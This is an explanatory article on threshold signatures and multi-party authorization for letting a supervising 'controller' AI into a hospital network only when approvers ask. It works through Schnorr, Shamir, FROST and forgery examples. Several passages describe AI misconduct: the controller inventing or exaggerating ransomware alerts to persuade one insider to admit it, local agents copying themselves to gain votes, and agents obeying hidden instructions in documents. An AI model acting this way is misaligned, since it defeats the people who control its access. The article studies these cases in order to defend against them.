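# Threshold and Multi-Party Authorization for Granting a Supervising AI Access

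## Letting a supervising AI in only on request

Multi-party authorization is a security rule that requires several people or systems to approve an action before it goes ahead. In the threshold version, an organisation names n approvers, and any k of them can approve an action. Armed forces, banks and cloud-computing companies use such rules for actions that nobody should be able to take alone. The same rule could apply to a supervising AI that stays outside a home, company, computer network or community and may enter only when those inside ask for it.

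A hospital network, for example, might include doctors, technicians, patient records, infusion pumps and several local AI agents that schedule beds, reorder drugs and monitor network traffic. Together these make up the domain. A much more capable AI, the controller, is outside the domain and may not enter uninvited. If ransomware starts to encrypt the pharmacy records at night and the technician on duty cannot stop it, the hospital sends a request. A gate, the software or hardware that guards the domain's boundary, checks the request and opens. The controller then enters under a grant, which is a signed statement of what it is there to do, which systems it may touch and when it must leave.

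Everything then depends on what counts as the hospital asking.

### Why the controller waits outside

Keeping the controller out of the hospital's systems until there is a job for it limits the damage it could do. An AI able to rebuild the pharmacy system can also read every record and alter every dose, and the hospital has no reliable way to check beforehand that it won't. The drawback is that permanent access would be quicker on the night of the ransomware attack.

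Some work in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, gives boundaries a larger role. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Its examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network and a national border. In everyday life, people cross such boundaries by following a protocol, usually asking permission.

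Critch's reason for caring about boundaries comes from bargaining theory. Standard models of negotiation give each side a fixed payoff if the talks fail. That payoff is fixed only if something protects it from the other side, and for many people the protection is being able to go home. A hospital negotiating access with a controller needs similar protection. It can hold out for a narrow grant, such as two hours on the pharmacy server, only if refusing keeps the controller out.

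Strict respect for boundaries, though, forbids too much. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made protecting boundaries a core part of a plan for safe advanced AI. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes an explanation that, under this plan, the AI could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary that the AI has to leave alone. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad discussed a similar case, in which a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a tumour. If the AI guarding the patient has no notion of consent, the patient cannot stop it from blocking the surgery. So a boundary needs a procedure that lets the person inside open it. davidad credited this idea of "boundary protocols" to Critch, and did not yet see how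 to work out the mathematics. Threshold authorization is a much more modest protocol, for the special case in which the boundary is a network gate and people consent by signing.

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a superhuman AI that keeps the peace without needing an invitation. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival AIs that could overpower it, within duties that the major powers had agreed in advance. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* instead suggests making those inside better at defending themselves, and compares protection from outside to keeping a child indoors all day. With an invited controller, which falls between these two designs, local staff and agents handle what they can and call for help with the rest. This suits harms that stay inside the domain. If the hospital's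 laboratory were leaking a dangerous pathogen into the city, a rule that let the hospital refuse help would be hard to defend, and Neyman's design would be easier to justify.

### Who speaks for the hospital

davidad's patient is one person with one body. A hospital has thousands of people in it, and they will not agree. A reader who commented on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* noted that the boundaries of communities and municipalities depend at first on culture, local law and custom, and so vary wildly. The same goes for who may open them. Somebody has to write the list down.

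International lawyers have long worked on a version of this problem, because states sometimes invite foreign armies in. *Intervention by Invitation* (Perisic, 2019) sets out the requirements for valid consent. It must precede the intervention, be express and clear, be free of defects such as coercion or fraud, and come from an entity entitled to act for the government. A gate can check most of this mechanically, because the grant carries a time, a purpose and a scope, and the signer is either on the list or not, but it cannot check whether somebody tricked or frightened the signer.

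Who can approve a request matters as much as how many people approve it. In August 1968 five hardliners in the Czechoslovak Communist Party pleaded with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to intervene if their own efforts failed, and asked him to keep the plea strictly secret (Indra, Kolder and colleagues, 1968, *Letter from Czech Communist Politicians to Brezhnev Requesting Soviet Intervention*). Brezhnev later used the letter as a formal justification for the invasion, according to *Bilak, Vasil*, the Wilson Center's archive page on one of the signers. A rule that required only five signatures would have accepted this request, even though the five did not speak for the country and the Soviet side, which wanted to come in, was judging its own invitation. For the hospital, this means that the domain has to fix the list of approvers before any request arrives, and that the controller should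 have no part in choosing them.

Even an authorized signer can give away too much. Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 in which the great powers trade parts of Canada for the whole galaxy beyond Earth. Neyman argues that nobody should honour it today, because those powers did not speak for later people and had no idea what they were giving up. An open-ended grant signed by a tired hospital manager has the same two faults on a smaller scale, which is one reason grants should have a defined scope and an expiry date.

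Unlike human approvers, local AI agents on the list could copy themselves to gain votes. The hospital's scheduling agent, for example, could produce a majority by copying itself three times unless the permissions it can pass on are limited. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisational boundaries, requires each agent to act with a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation it works for. An agent that creates further agents should generally pass on only a subset of its own permissions.

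### One requester is one point of failure

If the hospital lets any one approver on its list call the controller in, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. A thief can copy the signing key from a technician's laptop. A caller who pretends to be from the pharmacy software's vendor can talk the night manager into signing. A local AI agent can follow instructions hidden in a document and send the request itself, with a valid signature.

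The controller itself may also persuade a person or agent inside to let it in. If it can exchange messages with them, it can warn of ransomware that doesn't exist or exaggerate a minor fault. It need not be hostile to do this, since a controller whose training rewarded it for fixing incidents might well learn to find them. If access takes only a single requester, the controller only has to convince one person or agent.

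Designers of financial software have run into the same weakness. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) says that a lone AI agent concentrates too much judgment and operational authority in one place, even with well-protected keys and strict policies. As a remedy, it describes splitting the roles of proposer, risk checker and executor among several agents and requiring a quorum before any irreversible transaction.

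*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) clarifies what the split achieves by separating the paths along which messages travel, the sets of signers who can authorize an action, and the agents able to carry it out. In the hospital, the agent that passes on the ransomware alarm need not be a signer, and the controller, which would do the work, should not be one. The paper defines an "authority cut" as the size of the smallest group of signers who, once compromised, can produce a valid authorization for a false claim. It is one if a single signer suffices and two if the rule requires two out of three. For admission, the authority cut is the collusion threshold, the smallest number of approvers who can together wrongly let the controller in.

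The result depends on three assumptions that are easy to break in a real hospital. Each approver must control a separate credential, honest approvers must not sign claims they have no support for, and the gate must count each party only once, even if it signs repeatedly. If the head of security and the deputy share a password, either of them can give both approvals.

### From two keys to k of n

The most familiar rule against acting alone comes from nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *AFI91-116* (2024) requires at least two authorized people at any operation involving such a weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. In American missile silos, the hardware also enforces the rule, because a launch requires two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in time, as Wellerstein explains in *Two-man rule* (2018).

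The US Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) requires more than the presence of two people. Each member of the pair must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. In one maintenance arrangement, two combination locks secure the entrance, and no team member may know both combinations. The guard who controls entry to a restricted zone may not form a team with someone already inside it. Staff may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but they must report the departure.

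Most of this also applies to granting a supervising AI access. A second approver who cannot read a network log adds little more than a signature. The system that controls access should not count as an approver. The hospital, like the Air Force, will have to decide what to do when there is no time to find a second approver.

Under a 2-of-2 rule, two people each hold a key and both must approve, so access can't be granted if either is unavailable. A k-of-n threshold avoids this by requiring only k of its n approvers, with k less than n. Any group of at least k approvers is called a quorum. The gate may count separate signatures or check a single threshold signature that k approvers compute jointly from their shares of one key.

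Suppose the hospital names three approvers: the medical director on call, the head of network security, and the local AI agent that watches traffic. The rule can fail in two ways. The first is wrongful admission, where the controller gets in even though the hospital's members, properly informed, would have refused. The second is a loss of liveness, where a legitimate request isn't granted in time, for example because an approver is asleep, has a flat phone battery, or refuses out of malice.

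| Rule | Approvers needed to admit the controller wrongly | Absences the rule can bear | Refusals that block a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Under 1-of-3, the pharmacy gets help even if two approvers are unreachable, but one successful phone call to the medical director also lets the controller in. This is less secure than having a single approver, since the attacker can choose among three targets. Under 3-of-3, the attacker has to get approval from all three. But one missing approver leaves the pharmacy encrypted until morning, and an attacker who has compromised only the traffic agent can block help by making that agent refuse. The 2-of-3 rule tolerates one compromised approver or one absent one, but if both happen at once and the compromised approver withholds its signature, only one willing signer is left and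 the pharmacy gets no help.

In general, admitting the controller takes k of n approvers, so the rule can tolerate n − k absences. With a fixed group, each additional approver required to guard against wrongful admission means the rule can tolerate one fewer absence. A larger group can raise both numbers, but the likelihood of wrongful admission, or of failing to admit the controller when it is needed, depends on how often each approver errs and whether they err together.

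Delay in letting a controller in can be dangerous, even though a controller that stays outside has done nothing. One commenter in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. A hospital whose local staff have come to rely on the controller is in a milder version of that position, and for its patients a request that takes six hours may be as bad as a refusal.

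The table also assumes that approvers fail separately. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which covers AI agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, gives the counterexample of a 3-of-5 rule in which three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date data source, so one fault is enough to carry the vote. The hospital could easily create the same weakness by accident. If the medical director and the head of security both learn of the ransomware from the traffic agent's alert, someone who forges that alert may get all three approvals without compromising any keys. A shared fault or deception of this kind is called a common cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that multi-party authorization works only when reviewers bring different context and make relatively uncorrelated errors, and that this assumption breaks down when AI agents replace human reviewers.

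### What kind of evidence there is

Some claims about thresholds can be proved or calculated. For example, one can prove that two key shares out of five reveal nothing useful, or calculate how often a 2-of-3 rule fails if each approver errs one time in twenty. These results are only as good as their assumptions. It takes an experiment to find out whether a person or an AI agent errs one time in twenty, and whether two of them err on the same request.

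In tests by Zhu and colleagues, two language models, Nemotron and Llama, still asked for the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials where the proof of authorization was invalid, and the gate carried out none of those requests. These results deserve different weight. The zero follows from how the gate works and would hold for any model, as long as every request has to pass through it. The percentages come from two models on one set of office-style tasks, and another model could do much better or worse. In a separate check with one model, a false claim backed by enough compromised signers passed the gate, which the definition of the authority cut implies is possible.

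Deployed systems face attackers with millions to gain and approvers who are away on holiday, both of which are mostly missing from a laboratory. The evidence comes mostly from finance and cloud computing, because nobody yet runs a controller like the one in the hospital example. It is also skewed, since a theft from a jointly controlled account makes the news, while a bad request that the second approver turned down usually doesn't. The known cases therefore show how quorums fail far better than they show how often. The approvers in these cases were mostly releasing a payment or an administrative change, whereas a controller keeps acting inside the domain after it is admitted. It may also be better than any thief at arguing for its own admission.

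## How a group key is split and used to sign

A gate has to distinguish real grants from forged ones, which it can do by checking a digital signature. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody later changes the grant, for example by extending its expiry from two hours to two years, the check fails.

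Bellare, Crites and colleagues argue that breaches and phishing are now so common that nobody should count on a signing key staying secret. A threshold signature scheme therefore splits the key among the approvers, but the gate still checks one ordinary signature against one public key.

### Signing with one key

Schnorr signatures are fairly easy to split, because the step that uses the private key takes only an addition and a multiplication. In the toy example here, the base number is g = 2, and every result is the remainder after dividing by p = 23. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every q = 11 steps, so we can replace any exponent with its remainder after dividing by 11.

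The private key is a number s, and the public key is Y = g^s. With s = 7, Y is 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Finding 7 from 13 is called the discrete logarithm problem. It takes seconds with numbers this small, but the scheme's security relies on the assumption that it is infeasible at full size, where there are about 2^252 possible keys.

To sign a grant, the holder of s takes three steps:

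1. Pick a random secret number r, called a nonce, and publish the commitment R = g^r.
2. Compute the challenge c by feeding R, Y and the text of the grant into a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number.
3. Compute the response z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair (R, z). The gate computes c itself and checks that g^z = R·Y^c. For a correctly produced signature, the two sides are equal because g^(r + c·s) = g^r·(g^s)^c.

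The nonce keeps the response from revealing the private key. The hash forces the signer to choose R before learning c. Without the hash, anyone could forge a signature by choosing a response first and then solving the gate's equation for R.

### Splitting the key

The usual way to split the key is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line and a single point does not. To split a secret so that any two approvers can recover it, a dealer picks a random line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each approver the line's height at a different nonzero value of x.

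Suppose the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each approver's key share is the remainder when f(x) is divided by 11. Approver 1 gets 10 from f(1) = 10, approver 2 gets 2 from f(2) = 13, and approver 3 gets 5 from f(3) = 16. For a threshold of three, the dealer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1.

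Any two approvers can find the height at zero from a weighted sum of their shares. If they sit at points a and b, the line through their shares has the height

f(0) = f(a) · b/(b − a) + f(b) · a/(a − b).

The two fractions are called Lagrange weights. In this arithmetic, dividing by a number means multiplying by the number that gives a product leaving 1. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1. Approver 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1) = 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves 7. Approver 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3), or 1/9, which is 5 because 9 × 5 = 45 leaves 1. The weighted sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7, the secret. The weights depend on who takes part. For approvers 1 and 2, they are 2 and 10, and 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 also leaves 7.

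One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Approver 1 knows that the line passes through height 10 at x = 1, but a secret of 0 fits with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 fits with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. No amount of computing power changes this, so the guarantee is stronger than the signature's, which assumes that an attacker's computing power is limited.

### Why the approvers should not put the key back together

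The simplest way to use the shares would be for two approvers to send them to a computer that rebuilds the key, signs the grant and deletes the key. While the key was on that computer, the hospital would again have a single point of failure. Anyone who controlled the computer could copy the key and sign as many grants as they liked without any approver. On the night of the ransomware attack, the computer is quite likely to be on the network the attacker has already broken into.

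Threshold Schnorr signing avoids this, because the response z = r + c·s never multiplies one secret by another. Approvers 1 and 3 each choose their own nonce, r₁ and r₃, and treat the sum as the group's nonce. The private key s is the weighted sum of their shares, 7s₁ + 5s₃. Putting both into the formula and regrouping gives

z = (r₁ + c·7·s₁) + (r₃ + c·5·s₃).

The first bracket contains only approver 1's secrets and the second only approver 3's, so each approver can compute their own bracket alone. Adding the two results gives the same response as signing with the whole key.

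In the worked example, approver 1 picks the nonce 4 and approver 3 picks 9. Approver 1 publishes 2^4 = 16, and approver 3 publishes the remainder of 2^9 = 512, which is 6. A coordinator, the machine that passes messages between them, multiplies 16 by 6 to get 96, which leaves a remainder of 4, so R = 4. We assume that hashing R, the public key and the grant gives a challenge of 5.

| | Approver 1 | Approver 3 | Combined |
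| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key share | 10 | 5 | never computed |
| Lagrange weight | 7 | 5 | |
| Secret nonce | 4 | 9 | never computed |
| Commitment | 16 | 6 | R = 4 |
| Response | 4 + 5·7·10 = 354, leaves 2 | 9 + 5·5·5 = 134, leaves 2 | z = 4 |

The gate receives R = 4 and z = 4. It first computes 2^4 = 16. It then computes 13^5, which leaves a remainder of 4, and multiplies that by R to get 4 × 4 = 16. The two results match, so the gate opens, and nobody had to rebuild the number 7 to sign the grant.

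The coordinator can also check each response separately, which helps identify an invalid one. Approver 1's own public value is 2^10 ≡ 12 (mod 23), and the challenge times the weight is 5 × 7 = 35 ≡ 2 (mod 11). The response of 2 should therefore satisfy 2^2 ≡ 16 × 12^2 (mod 23), and both sides equal 4.

### What the toy version leaves out

An attacker can try all eleven possible keys, but the assumed challenge is a worse flaw. An outsider who knows in advance that the challenge is 5 can pick the response 1 and solve for R = 12. The gate then computes 2^1 = 2 on one side and 12 × 4 = 48 on the other, which is also 2 modulo 23, so the forgery passes. In the real scheme, a new R produces a new challenge, so this forgery fails.

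Approvers must also use each nonce only once. Suppose approver 1 reuses the nonce 4 for a second grant with a challenge of 8. The response is 4 + 8·7·10 = 564, which is 3 modulo 11. Anyone who subtracts the first response from the second gets 1 = 3·7·s₁ modulo 11, and the only solution is s₁ = 10, approver 1's key share.

A subtler attack works even when every nonce is fresh. Suppose an attacker has compromised approver 3 and asks approver 1 to sign two harmless grants at once, each letting the controller read one printer's error log. Approver 1 opens both sessions with the nonces 1 and 3 and publishes the commitments 2 and 8. After seeing these, the attacker tries different nonces for approver 3 until the two challenges are 2 and 3. Approver 1 then answers 1 + 2·70 = 141, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 3 + 3·70 = 213, which leaves a remainder of 4.

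Those two answers add up to 13, which leaves 2. Approver 1 would have given the same answer in the worked example, with a nonce of 4 and a challenge of 5. The attacker adds approver 3's response of 2 and has a valid signature, R = 4 and z = 4, on a grant that approver 1 has never seen. In a full-sized group, finding challenges with the right sum takes far too long with only two open sessions, but becomes practical with a few hundred. A local AI agent that handles many requests at once could easily have that many open. Cryptographers call the search for such challenges the ROS problem, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) lists resistance to it among the advantages of newer schemes.

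### How FROST binds a nonce to one request

FROST, a protocol Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020, blocks this attack and still needs only two rounds of messages. Its reference description is RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024). An internet research group published it as information for implementers, not as a standard.

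In the first round, each approver picks two nonces, d and e, and publishes a commitment to each. In the second round, the coordinator sends every approver the message and the full list of commitments. Each approver hashes the group's public key, the message, the list and their own identifier to get a number ρ, called the binding factor, and then signs with the nonce d + ρ·e.

Suppose approver 1's two nonces are 2 and 3. A binding factor of 8 gives 2 + 8 × 3 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11, the nonce in the worked example. If the attacker changes anything in the request, such as approver 3's commitment or one word of the grant, the hash changes, and so does the binding factor. A factor of 5 would make approver 1's nonce 6. The attack on parallel sessions relied on knowing approver 1's commitments and then trying values for approver 3 until the sum worked. In FROST, each new trial also changes the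 commitment the attacker is trying to match. For the same reason, nobody can reuse an approver's response for another message or group of signers.

Connolly and colleagues require each approver to delete its nonces after signing. They also forbid approvers from deriving nonces from the message by a fixed rule. Single signers often do this, but when several parties sign together, it can expose the whole key.

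Any approver the coordinator selects can stop a FROST signing attempt by sending a bad response or going silent, because every selected approver has to finish. The coordinator can identify the sender of a bad response with the check shown above, replace that approver, and start again with fresh nonces. The wrapper protocol ROAST handles such failures automatically, though it cannot replace a share that nobody contributes.

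### What the proofs guarantee

An attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 approvers cannot produce a valid signature on a grant that the honest approvers did not sign, even if the attacker can get them to sign other messages of the attacker's choice. This guarantee depends on discrete logarithms being hard, though the proof uses a somewhat stronger version of that assumption and also treats the hash function as perfectly random. The approvers must have received their key shares securely, either from an honest dealer or through a protocol that creates the shares without a dealer, and their nonces must be truly random.

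The phrase "did not sign" is imprecise, because in a threshold scheme some honest approvers may have signed while others have not. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of the guarantee, numbered from 0 to 4. Under a 3-of-5 rule with one compromised approver, level 0 protects a grant only if no honest approver has contributed to a signature on it. Level 1 still protects it after one honest approver has contributed, which matters if the head of security signs a fraudulent request and the medical director then spots the fraud. A proof of level 0 implies level 1, but with a weaker bound on the attacker's chances. For this group the bound is ten times weaker, a negligible loss at full key size.

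The higher levels tie a signature to one request and set of signers, and protect against attackers who tamper with the commitments approvers publish in advance. FROST reaches level 3 if a trusted dealer created the key, and level 4 if each approver also signs its commitments with a separate key. If the approvers created the key together, the proofs Wang and colleagues cite for FROST establish only the first two levels. A faster variant called FROST2 stops at level 2. The paper's own variant, FROST2+, reaches level 4 and ran 64 to 79 percent faster than FROST when the approvers prepared their nonces beforehand.

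The difference between levels matters when investigating a bad admission. At level 4, nobody can frame an honest approver for a forged signature. Connolly and colleagues recommend against an optimisation that speeds up FROST, because it removes the guarantee that the approvers who begin a signing session are the ones who produced the signature.

The earlier proofs also assume static corruption, in which the attacker chooses which approvers to compromise before the protocol starts. An adaptive attacker first watches to see, for example, who answers requests at night, and then targets those people. Adaptive corruption is the more realistic threat to a hospital, and a persuasive controller would proceed in much the same way.

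*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves that FROST withstands an adaptive attacker who compromises up to half of k − 1 approvers, under the same assumptions as before. Under a 3-of-5 rule that is one approver, while the proof against a static attacker allows two. Extending the adaptive proof to all k − 1 requires a new assumption that a certain linear algebra problem is hard, though the paper proves that it is hard for some group sizes.

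Crites (2026), in the talk *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, explained how an attack could work. The attacker would build a forgery from the approvers' public values alone, then compromise exactly the approvers whose shares complete it. Nobody knows how to find the right set of approvers efficiently, and the search is equivalent to a well-studied problem in coding theory. The proofs therefore have a gap, but nobody has a working attack. Newer schemes close the gap, including the two-round variant in *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025), which is secure against adaptive attackers up to the full threshold and doesn't need the new assumption.

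The gap hardly matters for a group the size of the hospital's. A static proof also covers an adaptive attacker if one can guess in advance which approvers the attacker will compromise. There are ten ways to choose two approvers out of five, so the bound on the attacker's chances becomes ten times weaker. With 11-of-20 the factor is about 185,000, and a full-sized key has enough security margin to tolerate that. With 64-of-128 it is around 2^124, which makes the argument useless. A company that wanted hundreds of AI agents to share one key would therefore need the newer schemes.

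### Why ECDSA is harder to split

Many existing systems accept only ECDSA, a signature scheme used by Bitcoin and much of the web. An ECDSA response is (h + x·s)/r, where h is the hash of the message, x is a public number computed from the nonce, s is the private key and r is the nonce. The signer has to divide by one secret, r, and multiply by another, s. If several approvers each hold a piece of both, the product contains cross terms, such as approver 1's piece of 1/r times approver 3's piece of s, that no single approver can compute. The approvers need an extra protocol to multiply these pieces without revealing them to each other, along with proofs that nobody cheated. Companies widely use schemes that do this, but the schemes have more parts where a programmer can make a mistake. A hospital building a new gate has no reason to choose ECDSA.

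### Three ways to count approvals, and a fourth

The hospital could also use a multisignature instead of a split key. Each approver then has a complete key, and the gate counts valid signatures from the approvers on its list. Safe, a widely used type of account on the Ethereum blockchain, works like this. Some multisignature schemes, such as MuSig2, merge the signatures into a single Schnorr signature. MuSig2 normally needs all the signers to take part, so it suits an n-of-n rule.

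With quorum approval, approvers log in and approve, and software counts the approvals. Once there are enough, the software allows access or signs the grant with a master key. This key is often kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) points out that the module is still a single point of compromise, because an attacker who can make it sign does not need the quorum.

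*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, July 2026) proposes combining ordinary signatures with a split secret. Each approver signs the request with their own key and also contributes to a "seal". To prepare the seals, the approvers create two random numbers, a and b, for each future request. Each approver holds only Shamir shares of a and b, so no one knows either number in full. When a request arrives, everyone hashes it to the same number x. Each approver uses their shares of a and b to compute their share of a·x + b, then signs that share and sends it to the gate. The gate checks the signatures, compares the shares with commitments from the setup, and combines k of the shares into the seal. Each pair of numbers works for only one request.

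An attacker who has copied k signing keys can pass any gate that only counts signatures, but also needs the shares to produce the seal. However, approving a request reveals that approver's shares for it, so if the request never goes through, someone with the stolen signing keys could reuse those shares for a different request. The proposal therefore advises freezing such half-used seals as soon as anyone discovers a theft. The added protection also depends on approvers storing their signing keys and shares separately, because a break-in to a laptop that holds both exposes both. So far the implementation is a demonstration program with tests for 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 groups, and the setup protocol that a real deployment would need is still an open question.

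| Mechanism | Who can see which approvers signed | What a compromised gate can do | How membership changes | Does a whole key ever exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold signature | The coordinator; the signature itself does not show it | Open its own door, but not sign grants for other gates | Approvers create new shares; the public key can stay the same | Not during signing; briefly at setup if a dealer makes the key |
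| Multisignature, counted by the gate | The gate and anyone who reads the grant | The same | The hospital edits the gate's list of public keys | There is no group key; each approver has a whole key of their own |
| Quorum approval with a master key | Whoever can read the software's log | If it holds the master key, sign any grant for any gate that trusts it | An administrator edits a list | Yes, permanently |
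| Signatures plus a seal | The gate | Open its own door, but not produce a seal | New public keys at the gate and a new batch of seals | No group signing key; each approver has a whole key of their own |

An attacker who takes over a gate can let the controller in without checking any signature, whichever mechanism the hospital uses. The mechanism does affect how many sites the attacker can open. Suppose a hospital group has twenty sites, each with its own gate, and all the gates trust the same approvers. With a threshold signature or a multisignature, an attacker who takes over one gate can open only that site. If the software that counts approvals also holds the master key, an attacker who takes over that software can open all twenty.

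A threshold signature does not reveal who approved a grant. This prevents a controller from reading the names on past grants and learning whom to persuade next time. But after a wrongful admission, the hospital will want to know who approved it, and investigators won't be able to find out from the signature. The coordinator could keep a private record, but that record would have to be as trustworthy as the approvals themselves.

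*The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* explains what determines the choice in other systems. A Bitcoin account that expects one signature accepts nothing else, so its owners must either split the key or trust one device with all of it. The hospital writes the rules for its own gate, so it can have the gate count five ordinary signatures instead. This is probably the better starting point for a small group of approvers, because there is less to get wrong and each grant includes a record of who signed. The administrator who can edit the gate's list of approvers then needs watching as closely as any approver, because adding enough fake approvers has the same effect as stealing enough real approvers' keys. Threshold signatures make more sense if the gate is a product the hospital can't reprogram, or if the approvers' names have to stay hidden.

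### Standards and quantum computers

Someone with a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and so forge Schnorr and ECDSA signatures, whether or not the key is split. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow signatures with this weakness by 2035. A US executive order of June 2026 sets an earlier deadline of the end of 2031 for the most important federal systems. A gate installed now could easily still be in use then.

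NIST's main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA is hard to split because its private key consists of small numbers, and the signer must discard any candidate signature with numbers large enough to leak information about the key. Lagrange weights can be huge, so multiplying small shares by them produces numbers too large for the scheme. One remedy masks the weights with random noise, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts the resulting signatures at about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size, and standard software rejects them. In January 2026, the same paper reported finding no earlier scheme for thresholds from 9 to 32 that combined the standard format with a practical success rate.

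That gap has since narrowed. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a protocol that lets any number of approvers produce signatures that unmodified ML-DSA software accepts. The approvers prepare nonces in advance and keep those that are certain to pass one of the size checks, which is 31.7 percent of them at the middle security level. Kao and Chang also prove that, for a whole class of such protocols, an attacker can recover the key after about 2^30 (roughly a billion) signatures, which limits how many times a key can be used safely. A busy payment network might reach that number, but a hospital that signs ten grants a day would need almost 300,000 years.

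None of these protocols is a standard yet. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. Submissions must include a proof of security against approvers who actively cheat, but need only a reasoned technical argument for security against adaptive attackers. By October 2026, NIST had collected 60 preview papers in three rounds. FROST is among them, and three teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA. The original timetable called for complete submissions by 19 October 2026, but NIST has put off confirming the deadlines until after the third round of talks. NIST won't pick a winner, but it expects to publish a first report in about 2027 that will describe the schemes and may recommend further work.

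A multisignature avoids the wait. The hospital can issue its approvers ordinary ML-DSA keys one at a time without changing the counting rule. The seal in the July 2026 proposal has the same advantage, which was the main reason for proposing it.

### What a valid signature cannot show

The proofs establish that signing a grant takes at least k key shares, but not that k people or agents read, understood or wanted the grant. The gate cannot detect whether one person is using two approvers' shares, or whether both approvers have believed the same forged alert.

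Connolly and colleagues recommend that each participant check a message before signing it, so that nobody can use the participant to sign whatever they like. They leave the method of checking to whoever builds the application. For payments, software can at least test whether a message is a well-formed transaction. It is harder to test whether the pharmacy server really needs a powerful AI with access to every dose. If a local AI agent signs every correctly formatted request, its share counts toward the threshold even though it hasn't judged whether the request is justified. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* concedes that bribing or coercing k members defeats the seal, as it does multisignatures and threshold signatures.

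In the worked example, the gate receives R = 4 and z = 4 and computes 16 on both sides. The result would be the same if approver 3 had spent an hour studying the ransomware alert, or if a thief had copied approver 3's share the week before and used it to sign.

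## What approvers sign, and why the controller cannot act alone

A signature protects only the text it covers. If the hospital's approvers sign a message that reads "admit the controller", whoever carries it to the gate can decide which controller to admit, for how long and for what purpose. European rules for remote payments tie a customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) call for the same link for AI agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if it commits to that exact action and a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself.

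### The grant, field by field

On the night of the ransomware attack, the hospital's grant could contain the fields below. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a longer text.

| Field | Entry | Abuse if the field is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Public key, model version, digest of the operator's instructions | A different or retrained model enters on the same approval |
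| Gate | Pharmacy network, main site | The grant also opens the hospital group's other sites |
| Purpose | Stop the ransomware and restore the pharmacy records | The controller uses its permitted access for something else |
| Systems and actions | Read network logs and backups; isolate and restore the pharmacy server; no changes to doses | The controller widens its own scope |
| Start and expiry | 02:30 to 04:30 | Someone holds the grant back and uses it later |
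| One-time number | A fresh random number from the gate | Someone replays the grant after the controller has left |
| Policy version | Digest of the rule that requires two of the three approvers | Someone swaps in a weaker rule |
| Evidence | Digest of the alert, log extract and summary on the approvers' screens | Approvers see different stories, and nobody can prove it afterwards |

A public key identifies only whoever holds the matching private key. The company that runs the controller could retrain it or give it new instructions and still keep the same key. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) therefore has the user sign a digest of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the model. The hospital still needs a way to check which model is running, because the operator could report the wrong version.

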